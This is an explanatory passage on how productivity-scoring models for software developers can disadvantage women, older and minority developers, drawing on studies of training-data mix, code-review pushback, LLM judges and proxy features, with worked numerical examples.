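Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, asked how much a group gains from a larger share of the training data. They describe a group's error with a formula that, with simpler symbols, looks like this:

group error ≈ a / (examples from the group)^p + b / (all examples)^q + c

The term with a is the error that only examples from the group itself can reduce, and the term with b is the error that examples from anyone can reduce. The error c remains even with unlimited data. The exponents set how fast the a and b terms shrink. With p = 0.5, four times as many examples from the group halve the first term, as in the square-root rule.

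Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets by training models on many different mixes, and the results varied a lot. In a task that classified photos by whether their subject moves by air or by land, p was 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles, and examples from the other group hardly helped. For skin cancer in patients of 55 and over, p was only 0.20, so quadrupling that group's images would cut the first term by about a quarter. For women in the census income data, p was 0.018, and the number of women in the sample barely mattered, though the total number of people did. They warn against taking the exact values too seriously, because quite different values can fit the same data.

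Suppose two groups share the same weights, but one always scores a fixed amount higher than the other for the same features, and the model has a separate starting value for each group. Estimating that starting value from n examples of a group raises the group's expected squared error by a fraction 1/n, which is 1% with 100 examples and 25% with four. A company therefore does not need thousands of people from every group to learn a fixed difference like this.

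The formula also implies that a small group can need a larger share of the training data than its share of the workforce, even if the employer cares only about the average error over everyone. If the groups are equally hard to learn and p is 0.5, a group that makes up 5% of the workforce should supply about 12% of the training data. This is because the first few examples from a group reduce its error much more than the thousandth example from the majority reduces the majority's error.

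In the experiments, overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than about 10% of the photos, or older patients less than about 20% of the skin images. Between the extremes, overall error stayed fairly flat while the groups' separate errors still changed considerably. An employer who checks only overall accuracy could therefore miss most of the effect of changing the mix of groups.

Many companies can't collect more data, and the usual substitute is to give each example from the small group more weight when fitting the model. Rolf and colleagues found that this helped most when a group was very scarce. It had little effect on the random forests they trained on census and online-course data, and it made predictions of book ratings worse. In the commit example, giving B developers more weight has the same effect as moving down the table, which changes the scores but not the ranking.

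Adding training data can make a model worse. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images, all of them harmless lesions. Leaving out that study raised the model's chance of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random harmless one from 89.0% to 90.5% on images from the other studies. Adding a large batch of commits from one unusual team to a software company's training data might similarly make its productivity scores less accurate.

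If the model is flexible enough to fit both groups at once, a group with a 5% share will do as well as it would with 50% once the sample is large enough, as the formula implies. The formula does not cover less flexible models, such as the one in the commit example. There, group B's squared error for an output of 20 stays at about 97 with a 5% share, even with a million developers.

Later work has further weakened the case for exact balance. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of a simple model for 117,649 different mixes of four subgroups in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. Equal shares gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the subgroups, and a tenth of the mixes, including some very uneven ones, reached at least 91.8%. The calculation assumes that each subgroup's features follow a bell curve, but in tests on images and text, many uneven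 mixes also did about as well as equal shares.

Rolf and colleagues used small pilot samples of book reviews, 2,500 from each of two genres, to estimate the best share of training data to take from each genre. Using these estimates lowered the error for the worse-off genre on average. But when they planned a training set of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilot samples. An employer might learn from a pilot of that size that a group needs more data, but the exact percentage would be unreliable.

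### When a narrow sample does no harm

A model trained on one group scores another correctly if the same relation between features and output holds in both groups, the model can represent that relation, and the training sample varies enough to determine it. The sample with only group A did not vary enough.

The models that estimate effort from code may meet this condition for some groups. Their features describe the change itself, and there is no obvious reason the same Java change would take a competent woman longer than a competent man. If it doesn't, a model trained only on men's commits could estimate women's hours well. The argument is weaker for developers who use screen readers, because the same change may take them a different amount of time, and for groups that do different kinds of work, such as a team that mostly maintains old systems. Nobody has published a test of either model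 on these groups.

Evidence from other fields suggests that a group's share of the training data sometimes makes no difference to a model's accuracy on that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, trained models on images and text, then trained them further on 11 versions of each dataset. The versions were the same size, but a chosen group's share rose in steps from 0% to 100%. For chest X-rays, the model was as accurate on older patients when the further training included none of them as when it included only them. For skin images, however, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the further training included none from that source.

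A test with handwritten digits shows why. The model had to classify each digit as odd or even. Half the digits were red and half green, but colour was irrelevant to the task. When the model's further training included only red digits, it still did well on green ones. But when that training left out the digits below 5, its accuracy on those digits dropped sharply, because examples of 6 and 8 don't show that 4 is even.

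Alloula and colleagues explain the difference by how far apart the groups lie in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each input before deciding. They measure the distance from 0 (the groups look identical to the model) to 1 (they never overlap), comparing only cases with the same correct answer. If the distance is at most ε, and the further training adjusts only the final step of the model, then changing a group's share can change its accuracy by at most

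2ε + the change in overall accuracy.

With a distance of 0.02 and no change overall, the group's accuracy can change by at most four percentage points. In the researchers' data, larger distances went with greater sensitivity to a group's share, and distances were generally larger for technical differences than for demographic ones. When the researchers adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised accuracy by about three points.

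If software is anything like radiology, an employer might gain more from covering different merge settings, programming languages and working patterns than from matching the percentage of women. That is a guess, since the study has no data on developers and tested only yes-or-no decisions. The base models had also seen some examples of every group. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the effect of a group's share was up to ten times as strong. They warn that people could misuse their results as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

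### Biased data or biased programmers?

People choose the training data and build the models, so a more diverse or better-informed team might notice the wrong scores and fix the problem. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Biased Programmers?* by having about 400 AI engineers each build a model to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. The experiment did not involve developer productivity.

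About 80% of the engineers were students in a machine-learning course at a large research university, who did the task as graded homework. The students averaged 1.2 years of work experience, and 31% had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The rest were freelancers hired online, who averaged 3.9 years. (The summary lists 60 freelancers, or 20% of the total, but 20% of 400 engineers would be 80.) Of all the engineers, 71% were men. By ethnicity, 52% were East Asian, 28% White, 15% Indian, and only about 5% Black or Latino.

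The data came from an OECD survey of adult skills, in which people had taken a standardised test. The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four groups:

- The control group received training data with realistic selection problems.
- A second group received representative data.
- A third received the control group's data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last group received the control group's data, the reminder, and a short jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

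*Biased Programmers?*, the plan registered by Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), describes the skewed data as a "dataset of convenience" with selection bias against women. The data favoured people who fit the stereotype of who is good at maths. This is worse than just having few women, because the women in the sample are not typical of women in general. Suppose half of all women score 230 and half score 270, and men have the same scores, so both groups average 250. If a sample includes all the low-scoring women but only half of the high-scoring ones, its women average 243. A model trained on it would learn a seven-point disadvantage for women that doesn't exist. An employer could create the same effect by training on developers who stayed for five years, if the best women tended to leave earlier.

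Every engineer's model then predicted scores for the same 20,000 people, who were representative of the population and whose real scores the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions in total. The researchers also gave the models pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, so any difference in the prediction came from gender. To see whether incentives mattered, they varied the accuracy students needed to pass and the extra credit for doing better. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

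Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data was the main cause of biased predictions, and that engineers with representative data built less biased models. They attribute a third of the benefit of better data to the engineers' behaviour: those with better data worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives, presumably because an extra hour of work achieved more. Their four-page summary gives no other effect sizes, only the direction of the results, so it doesn't show how many test points of bias the better data removed.

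The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased models. This is some evidence about women, since there were over 100 of them, but very little about Black and Latino engineers, who made up five percent of the 400 engineers. That is 20 people, or about five in each of the four groups, so the study could have detected only a huge difference.

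Diversity did help in another way. Two men's models tended to make mistakes on the same people, while a man's and a woman's models made more independent mistakes, so averaging across gender gave better predictions. The arithmetic is simple. If two models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

(1 + r) / 2.

With an invented correlation of 0.6 this is 0.8, and with no correlation it is 0.5. A company could use this by having several people build models separately and averaging the results. Averaging would not remove a shared error that comes from training all the models on the same skewed sample.

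The reminder about bias made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance. It did much less to reduce bias, perhaps because the engineers checked their work more carefully without knowing what to change. Engineers who understood the technical paper's advice did reduce bias. Most did not follow it, however, and their models were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Understanding was not randomly assigned, so those who followed the advice may have been better engineers to begin with. The experiment ran in 2019, and engineers can now ask an AI coding tool to apply a standard correction, so failure to follow the advice may be less common today.

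The experiment supports fixing the training data for productivity scores before relying on reminders or on who builds the model. But its conditions favoured better data, because everyone had taken a standardised test and the researchers could check each prediction against a real result. Ruth's employer has only her managers' ratings, and a more representative set of developers would not correct those ratings.

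## Are the ratings that the models learn from biased?

Suppose Ruth's managers rate women's work 10% lower than equal work by men, so a woman who deserves a 3.0 gets a 2.7. A model that predicts the ratings accurately has to learn the 10%. How much of it a developer loses depends on what her features reveal about her sex. Let q be the rating her work deserves, and let p be the share of women among the people in the training data with features like hers. The best prediction of the managers' rating is then

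score = (1 − p) × q + p × 0.9q = q × (1 − 0.1p).

If the features carry no information about sex and 20% of the training population are women, p is 0.2 for everyone. Everyone loses 2%, so the ranking stays the same. If the features identify sex perfectly, p is 1 for women and 0 for men, and women lose the full 10%.

A representative sample doesn't fix this. When the features reveal sex, women lose 10% whether they make up 5% of the training population or half of it. Adding women to the sample can even make their scores worse. A model trained only on men has p = 0 everywhere, so it would score women correctly as long as equal work produced the same features for both sexes. Adding reviews of women would introduce the penalty, and adding more would only make the model's estimate of it more precise.

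The usual accuracy test wouldn't favour a fair model either. Suppose that women who deserve a 3.0 get 2.7 on average from their managers, and that single ratings again have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Measured against those ratings, a model that gives the women 2.7 has an expected squared error of 0.8² = 0.64, and a model that gives them 3.0 has one of 0.64 + 0.3² = 0.73, so an employer who compared the two on accuracy would pick the biased one. Averaging the scores of several raters, as the Stanford team did with its ten, doesn't remove a bias that the raters share.

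All this matters only if raters give some developers lower ratings for equal work. Most of the evidence comes from code review, where colleagues judge one another's changes and the software records what happened.

### Pushback at Google

At Google, at least one other engineer must review each code change, and the review tool shows the author's full name and photo. Researchers there studied "pushback", which *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) defines as perceived unnecessary conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022) used data on more than two million reviews and found that pushback varied with the code author's gender, ethnicity and age.

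The table gives the odds of high pushback, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The figures for gender and ethnicity come from a news report, *Google looks to reduce pushback bias in developers software code review*, and the one for age comes from an interview with Murphy-Hill, InfoQ's *Unmasking Dev Productivity*. The last column converts the odds into percentages by assuming that the comparison group gets high pushback on 10% of its changes, which is an invented figure.

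| Author | Compared with | Odds, relative to comparison group | Share of changes with high pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Man | 1.21 | 11.9% |
| Latino | White | 1.15 | 11.3% |
| Asian | White | 1.42 | 13.6% |
| Black | White | 1.54 | 14.6% |
| Aged 60 or over | New graduate | about 3 | about 25% |

Pushback takes up the author's time, and it could also lower her productivity score. Extra rounds of review lengthen the time to merge, which some models use as a feature, and her manager may remember the arguments when rating her. Murphy-Hill and Cheng estimate that Google loses more than 1,000 engineer hours a day to excess pushback, or about 4% of the time engineers spend responding to reviewers.

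*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, which Murphy-Hill co-authored after moving to Microsoft, reports that the comparison controlled for the author's seniority and time at Google and for properties of the change. These controls can hide bias as well as remove false signs of it. If women need better work than men to reach a given level, their code at that level should get less pushback from fair reviewers, and the 21% figure would understate the bias. For age, controlling for level may instead overstate the bias. A 60-year-old at the same level as a 30-year-old has often been promoted more slowly, perhaps because of weaker work and perhaps because of earlier discrimination.

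The researchers explain the results with role congruity theory, which holds that people judge someone more harshly when stereotypes about their group clash with the role. They therefore expected Asian engineers to face less pushback than White engineers, but found the opposite. The gap is still real, but the theory doesn't explain it well.

Pushback is also hard to measure. Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed 1,317 developers at one company and matched their answers with review logs. Their log-based measures caught most of the reviews that developers had experienced as pushback, but also flagged many that they had not. If these false alarms are equally common in every group, they make the true gaps look smaller. If some groups get harder tasks, and harder tasks lead to longer reviews, the false alarms could create a gap by themselves.

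Hiding the author's name from reviewers would be a more direct test. Google asked 300 developers to review code this way, and found that reviews took about as long and were about as good as before. Murphy-Hill hopes that anonymous review will reduce the gaps in pushback, but the article gives no result on whether it did.

### Mixed results in open source

The evidence from open-source projects is much less consistent. An influential study by Terrell and colleagues found that GitHub projects accepted 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's. But among outsiders to a project, women whose gender was recognisable had an acceptance rate about 10% lower than women with gender-neutral profiles. In *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects*, Sultana, Turzo and Bosu (2022) checked whether such findings hold after accounting for the kind of change each person submits.

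The study covered 1,010 projects in 14 datasets. Ten datasets were single projects that use the review tool Gerrit, and four were groups of GitHub projects sorted by number of contributors. The controls included the author's experience, the size and complexity of the change, and whether it fixed a bug. Gender made a statistically significant difference to whether changes were accepted in 13 of the 14 datasets, favouring men in seven and women in six. Women's odds of acceptance were 0.51 times men's in LibreOffice and 0.62 times men's in the programming language Go, but 1.55 times men's in Qt and 1.15 to 1.27 times men's in the four GitHub groups. Women waited longer than men for a finished review in three datasets and a shorter time in seven.

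Adjusting for the kind of change and the author's experience sometimes reversed the result. Android accepted 81.3% of women's changes and 86.5% of men's, but women's adjusted odds of acceptance were 8% higher. At Whamcloud, women had a slightly higher acceptance rate but 16% lower adjusted odds. An employer who compares raw acceptance rates could therefore get the direction of the bias wrong.

Revealing one's gender in a profile picture didn't have a consistent effect either. The Go project accepted 75.0% of changes from women whose picture revealed their gender and 91.1% from women with a neutral picture. In the second-largest group of GitHub projects, the figures were 84.8% and 79.8%. These results may differ from those of Terrell and colleagues partly because Sultana and colleagues classified profiles by picture alone, while the earlier study also considered names.

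The exact odds for individual projects deserve little weight, because the regressions treat each code change as a separate observation and have no term for the individual author. An earlier study by Bosu and a colleague covered nine of the ten Gerrit projects and found that women made up less than a tenth of the regular contributors in each, so a few prolific women could determine a project's result. The reversals between projects still make it unsafe to assume that a penalty measured at one company applies at another.

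### The same code under a different title

Field studies can't fully separate the reviewer's bias from differences in the work, but an experiment can attribute the same code to different authors. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) describes one such experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which reviewers were more likely to reject a pull request if its supposed author was a woman or a computer program. Male and female reviewers were both harsher on code attributed to women, although they said they had ignored the author's gender. People may not notice what they look at. In a separate eye-tracking study, every participant looked at authors' profile pictures, but only 2% reported doing so.

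The Microsoft experiment in late 2025 tested the effect of job titles instead of gender. Each of the 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. The researchers randomly attributed each piece to a "Level 1 Engineer" or a "Principal Engineer" and added a sentence about whether the author had used AI. The supposed authors had gender-neutral names, such as Reese and Skylar, and a gender-neutral picture.

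Reviewers rated authors with the senior title 0.18 standard deviations more competent and their code 0.15 standard deviations better. They also considered junior authors more likely to give up easily and their code less readable and less secure. Senior reviewers showed no clear sign of favouring their own rank more than junior reviewers did. The title had no detectable effect on the number of comments or on whether reviewers would recommend the author for a job.

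The researchers then estimated how much of the seniority gap at Google might be bias. In the Google data, a staff engineer's odds of high pushback were 0.38 times those of a junior engineer. To compare odds with ratings, they assumed that pushback occurs when some underlying quantity passes a threshold, and that this quantity follows a logistic distribution, whose standard deviation is π/√3 ≈ 1.81. The gap in standard deviations is then

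ln(0.38) / 1.81 ≈ −0.53.

The effect of the title on rated competence was 0.178, about 33% of the 0.534 gap. On this estimate, that share comes from reviewers judging identical code differently, and the rest from differences in the work or from something the experiment didn't capture, such as relationships between colleagues.

The researchers call 33% an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it depends heavily on the choice of measure. Using the rating of the code instead of the rating of the author gives 0.148 / 0.534, or 28%. The number of comments is probably closer to pushback than either rating, and the experiment found no effect on it. The 33% also does not carry over to gender. By the same conversion, women's 21% higher odds at Google correspond to about 0.11 standard deviations, but nobody has published an experiment of this size that varies only the author's gender.

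### Colleagues who use AI

Reviewers may also mark people down for using AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* cites a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI 9% less competent (0.31 standard deviations). Nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (0.46, against 0.02 among adopters). The Microsoft engineers showed no detectable penalty.

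The two results fit together quite well. About 41% of the people at the Chinese company had adopted AI, so the average penalty should be around

0.41 × 0.02 + 0.59 × 0.46 ≈ 0.28,

which is close to the 0.31 that Gai and colleagues measured. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code, and the same sum gives 0.03. The Microsoft estimate was also 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. "Adopting" AI may not mean the same thing in both studies, but the pattern suggests that this bias fades as reviewers start to use the tools. An employer who trains a model on ratings from before that change would preserve the penalty after the raters had dropped it.

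Gai and colleagues also report that the penalty varies with the author's gender, and warn that requiring people to disclose AI use may harm marginalised groups. If the penalty is larger for women, a man and a woman who use the same AI tool equally well could get different ratings. The Microsoft experiment can't confirm or rule this out, because it kept the authors' gender ambiguous.

### Managers' reviews

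A manager's yearly rating is a more common label than a colleague's verdict on one piece of code, but there is less evidence about it. Textio, which sells software for writing workplace feedback, reports that women get 22% more feedback about their personality than men. Men are three times as likely as women to report being called "confident", and people under 40 are 2.5 times as likely as older people to report being called "ambitious". Compared with younger White men, women over 40 get more than four times as much feedback they can't act on.

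These figures cover the wording of reviews for workers in general, so they don't show whether managers give women or older developers lower ratings for equal work. They would matter most for a model that reads the text of reviews, since it could learn to reward the word "ambitious" and so favour younger people.

A rating can also be unfair when the manager has the facts right. *Systemic Gender Inequities in Who Reviews Code* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2023) found that the median woman among Google's full-time software engineers completed 162 reviews in 2019, while the median man completed 215. The gap was 25%, or 16.8% after adjusting for role, level, tenure, job type and team. Engineers tended to choose men to review their code, and software that recommended reviewers amplified this tendency. Men were also more likely to be registered owners of code, which makes a reviewer more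 useful because either the author or the reviewer of a change usually has to be an owner.

In his interview with InfoQ, Murphy-Hill described a technical lead whose teammates, probably all men, rarely sent her their code to review. She didn't mind, because it left more time for her own work. Then, in a performance review, her manager told her to do more code reviews to show leadership. The manager was right that she did few reviews, but a model trained on the resulting rating would count her teammates' choices as part of her performance. Correcting the manager's judgement would not solve this problem unless the correction also considered who had been given code to review.

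### Language models as judges

An employer that distrusts its managers' ratings could ask a language model to rate developers' work instead. There seems to be no published test for demographic bias in a language model that an employer uses to score developers. The closest experiments ask models to pick a team, choose between two pieces of code, or approve a solution to an exercise.

In *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) gave three models the profiles of 1,000 real GitHub users from five countries. The models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all older and inexpensive. Each model selected six people from each of 100 groups of ten candidates and assigned each of the six a task. They ran this ten times per model, for 3,000 team decisions in total. They then estimated how pronouns and country affected the odds of selection, controlling for features of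 the biography such as its length and the technologies it mentioned. An asterisk marks an effect that was not distinguishable from zero.

| Candidate | Compared with | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they/them | he/him | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| she/her | he/him | 0.79 | 1.10* | 1.05* |
| Nigeria | United States | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| Brazil | United States | 1.02* | 1.54 | 1.43 |
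| India | United States | 1.06* | 1.52 | 1.05* |

The models picked six candidates out of ten, so the starting chance of selection is 60%. An odds ratio of 0.79 lowers it to 54%, and one of 0.03 lowers it to about 4%. The introduction to *Once Upon a Team* lists Nigerian candidates among those with a lower chance of selection, but the results show the opposite for all three models.

Most of these effects are less certain than they look. The analysis assumes independent observations, but each candidate appears ten times per model. If a model made the same choice every time, the ten runs would contain no more information than one, and the true margins of error would be about 3.2 (√10) times as wide. GPT-4o-mini's odds for she/her would then have a 95% range of roughly 0.57 to 1.09, which includes 1, or no effect. Its result for Nigeria would also become uncertain, but its result for they/them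 is large enough to remain clear.

The study also compared people with different biographies, so the pronouns may not have caused the whole gap. An earlier study by Nakano and colleagues changed only a candidate's location and found that this could change ChatGPT's selection, which is better evidence of cause. Oddly, each extra year of experience that a candidate mentioned in the later study lowered the odds by 3% to 5%, depending on the model. An employer who used such a model could put older developers at a disadvantage without giving it their ages.

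The task assignments don't follow one stereotype. Parziale and colleagues conclude that the models gave women more supportive and communicative work and men more technical work. But with coding tasks as the baseline, DeepSeek was much less likely to give supportive tasks to candidates with she/her pronouns than to those with he/him pronouns (a ratio of 0.16). GPT-4o-mini was less likely to give them organisational tasks, which can lead to promotion (a ratio of 0.66).

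A separate experiment found a difference in women's favour. Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, had 59 people, about a quarter of them women, solve programming exercises with AI help. Women's and men's solutions passed tests about equally often and had similar quality scores. Language models then reviewed the solutions and approved women's more often. The gap ranged from 2.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 16.4 for models hosted by the company Groq, and only Groq's was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.04). With four providers, the chance of at least one such result when there is no real difference is

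1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15.

The 1,067 reviews also covered only 97 solutions, so each solution counted 11 times. This pilot is a reason to test for bias in either direction, but not a reason to expect language models to favour women.

Even without demographic bias, a language model's judgments of code may differ from developers'. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pairs of AI-written answers from which a developer had already chosen one. The best model in each of three settings agreed with the developer in 56% to 68% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. In a small sample of 30 examples, the majority of human annotators matched the original developer 67% to 83% of the time.

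Those figures for the models exclude every case where swapping the order of the two answers changed the choice. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with developers on 68.1% of the remaining code completions but only 55.6% of all of them, which implies that the order decided about 18% of cases. The models also preferred longer explanations in chat, where developers preferred shorter ones, and gave too little weight to clarity when judging code completions. A developer whose main strength is clear, concise code might get low scores from such a judge every month. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) adds that the wording of the prompt can shift a model's judgement of code, and cites earlier work in which adding redundant code also shifted it, even though the program still did the same thing.

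Mittal and colleagues didn't test for differences by gender, age or race, and their models judged AI-written answers, not people's work over several months. Scoring many commits would not average out a steady preference for longer explanations. If Ruth's managers have different biases, some may cancel out across the company, but if the company replaces all the managers with one language model, every developer faces the same bias.

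## Can a score disadvantage a group when it never sees gender, age or race?

Deleting sex, age and race from the training data often fails to prevent bias because other features carry some of the same information. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 reviews at Ruth's company are of women, everyone's work deserves a 3.0, and managers take 0.3 points off women's ratings. Suppose also that two thirds of the men and one third of the women sometimes commit code at weekends, which is unrelated to the quality of their work.

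If the data include sex, the best fit gives sex a weight of −0.3 and weekend commits a weight of zero. Without the sex column, the model can only compare the 1,200 people who commit at weekends with the 800 who don't. Women make up 11% of the first group and 33% of the second, so the average ratings are

3.0 − 0.3 × 0.11 ≈ 2.97 with weekend commits, and

3.0 − 0.3 × 0.33 ≈ 2.90 without.

The model learns to add 0.07 points for weekend commits. It has no information about sex, yet it reproduces part of the managers' bias. It also gives lower scores to the 533 men who make no weekend commits, although their managers rated them fairly.

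### How weak signals add up

A single weak proxy does little harm. In this example, women score on average only 0.02 points lower than men. But a real model may use dozens of features, and several weak proxies can together identify someone's sex fairly well.

Suppose there are six such signals, each present in two thirds of women and one third of men. The starting odds that a developer is a woman are 400 to 1,600, or 0.25. If the signals are independent of each other within each sex, each one that is present doubles the odds and each one that is absent halves them. With all six present, the odds are 0.25 × 2⁶ = 16, or a 94% chance that the developer is a woman.

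| Signals present, out of six | Share of women among such developers | Score for work that deserves 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 6% | 2.98 |
| 3 | 20% | 2.94 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.85 |
| 5 | 80% | 2.76 |
| 6 | 94% | 2.72 |

The average woman now scores 0.12 points below the average man, more than a third of the managers' full penalty. The size of this gap depends heavily on the six signals being independent. If they all come from the same cause, such as a long absence, together they reveal hardly more than one of them would.

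### Possible proxies in developer data

Some links between developers' records and protected attributes follow from how the records work, and researchers have measured a few others. Many are conjecture.

| Feature | What it might reveal | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of several months in commits | Leave, and through it pregnancy, sex or disability | Long leave produces a gap, but how well a gap predicts sex or disability is conjecture |
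| Time zone of commits | Country, and roughly national origin | Firm for some countries, much weaker for origin |
| Years since first commit | Age | Firm for long histories, weak for short ones |
| Completed code reviews | Sex | Measured at Google |
| Type of task | Sex | Indirect evidence from some open-source projects |
| Hours of activity | Caring duties, religion, disability | Conjecture |
| AI token use | Leave, age, sex, disability | Follows for leave if the feature is a total, otherwise conjecture |

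Time zones can reveal where a developer works. Git, the usual system for storing code, records the time of each commit and its offset from universal time. Only India and Sri Lanka use an offset of +5:30, so a model given this number can nearly identify the developer's country. But the offset doesn't reveal the origins of an Indian developer who works in California.

A long commit history implies a minimum age. Anyone who first committed code in 2001 is almost certainly over 35 now. A first commit in 2024 is less informative, since it could come from a new graduate or from someone who changed careers at 50.

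The link is best documented for code reviews. Women at Google completed fewer reviews than men, so Ruth's formula, which gives points for review comments, would probably favour men there. The evidence is less direct for types of task. When Sultana and colleagues adjusted for the kind of change and the author's experience, the gap in acceptance rates at Android reversed, so women and men there must have differed in at least one of these.

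A developer's hours of activity could reveal a parent who stops at three and starts again at nine, or an observant Jew who never commits code between sunset on Friday and sunset on Saturday. How much these hours reveal depends on when everybody else works. Plenty of people without children also work late, and an empty Saturday reveals almost nothing in a company where hardly anyone works at weekends.

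AI token use is the newest of these features. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so a token count shows how heavily someone uses AI tools. IBTimes UK's *Meta Engineer Burned $500K a Month on AI Tokens* describes a short-lived internal leaderboard at Meta that ranked employees by token use. Some staff reportedly saw low use as a sign of adapting badly to AI. The article relies partly on social media posts, so it is weak evidence of how Meta judged anyone. Any difference in token use by age or sex among people who are at work is conjecture. A disability could raise or lower someone's use, and a person who finds typing painful, for example, might use an AI tool far more than her colleagues do.

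### Testing for a proxy

An employer can check for proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the same features. This requires knowing the attribute for enough developers, even if the productivity model doesn't use it. The employer should test the second model on developers who weren't in its training data, not on held-out weeks from developers who were, because the model could recognise those developers by their habits.

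The AUC (area under the curve) is a better measure for this test than accuracy, because a model that labels everybody a man would be right 80% of the time at Ruth's company. The AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. In the example, weekend commits alone would give 0.67, and the six signals together would give 0.88.

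Small companies will struggle to interpret the result. With 20 women and 80 men, features unrelated to sex can easily give an AUC from 0.36 to 0.64. A result of 0.6 could therefore easily be chance, and even 0.5 would be only weak evidence that the features don't predict sex.

A high AUC shows that the features contain information about sex, but the productivity model may not use it. The AUC also doesn't show whether the features measure the work. The employer can test that by checking whether each feature still predicts output within each group.

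Another invented feature, for comparison with weekend commits, is whether a developer regularly repairs outages. Suppose this adds 0.4 points of real output, and half the men but only a quarter of the women do it. As before, managers take 0.3 points off every woman's rating. The table shows how much higher the average rating is for developers with each feature than for those without it.

| Feature | Among men | Among women | Everyone together |
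|---|---|---|---|
| Commits at weekends | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Repairs outages | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Weekend commits predict ratings only when men and women are pooled, so they are a proxy for gender and add nothing about the work. Repairing outages predicts ratings within both groups, so it is relevant to the job, but it is also a proxy. Because it is a weak sign that the developer is a man, the model would still give 0.05 points too much credit for it.

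This test works even though the ratings are biased, because a penalty that is the same for every woman cancels out when women are compared with each other. It can fail if the bias depends on the feature. For example, if managers admire people who work at weekends, weekend commits will predict ratings among men and among women, even when they add nothing to output. The employer then needs some other measure of output, such as finished projects.

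It also needs enough people. With 400 women in the data and ratings that scatter by 0.8 points, the margin of error for a difference among women is nearly 0.2. That is small enough to distinguish 0.4 from zero, but too large to detect a real effect of 0.07.

### Relevant features that differ between groups

There is little to be said for keeping weekend commits in the model. Repairing outages is a harder case.

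The argument for keeping the feature is that customers need working software, and developers who restore it deserve credit. Dropping the feature would also hurt some of the women the change was meant to help. Suppose the managers' ratings were fair, so that developers who repair outages deserve 3.4 and those who don't deserve 3.0. If nothing else distinguished the developers, removing the feature would give everyone the overall average of 3.18. Women's average would rise from 3.10 to 3.18, but the women who repair outages would each lose 0.22 points.

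The argument for dropping this feature is that fewer women do this work, perhaps because they have less opportunity to. Outages may happen at night, when people who look after small children can't be on call, or managers may offer the shifts to men. The feature would then measure opportunity as well as skill, as the count of code reviews did at Google.

Often a better measure makes this choice unnecessary. The employer could count outages repaired *per on-call shift*, which would remove the gap if women do half as many shifts as men but handle them equally well. Developers who worked 20 night shifts might object to getting the same score as someone who worked two, and for a bonus that objection would be reasonable. For a promotion that depends on skill, the rate seems fairer. The right version of the feature depends on the decision, and an employer that uses one score for bonuses, promotions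 and layoffs will probably get at least one of them wrong. The choice can also matter legally, especially when a less harmful measure would serve the employer equally well.

AI token use seems a much weaker measure of work than repairing outages. People can raise their count by giving an AI tool pointless tasks, and Chen and Stratton found that firms adopting AI agents produced far more code but hardly more finished work. An employer that wants to include token use in a score should first check whether developers who use more tokens finish more work than otherwise similar developers who use fewer.

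### How leave lowers a score

Taking leave can lower an employee's score even if every manager is fair, because it reduces the activity that the score measures. *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a comment by the US law firm Holland & Hart, gives the example of an employee who takes twelve weeks of protected leave and so makes fewer commits than a colleague who worked throughout.

Put numbers on it. Two developers each make 10 commits in every week they work, and the employer averages their commits over 26 weeks. The one who worked throughout has an average of 10. The one who took twelve weeks off made 140 commits in 14 weeks, and 140 / 26 ≈ 5.4. With Ruth's formula, counting only the commits, they get

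2.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.2 and

2.2 + 0.1 × 5.4 ≈ 2.7.

The threshold is 3.0, so the model flags the second developer, who worked at the same pace as the first. Dividing by the 14 weeks she worked would give both developers 3.2.

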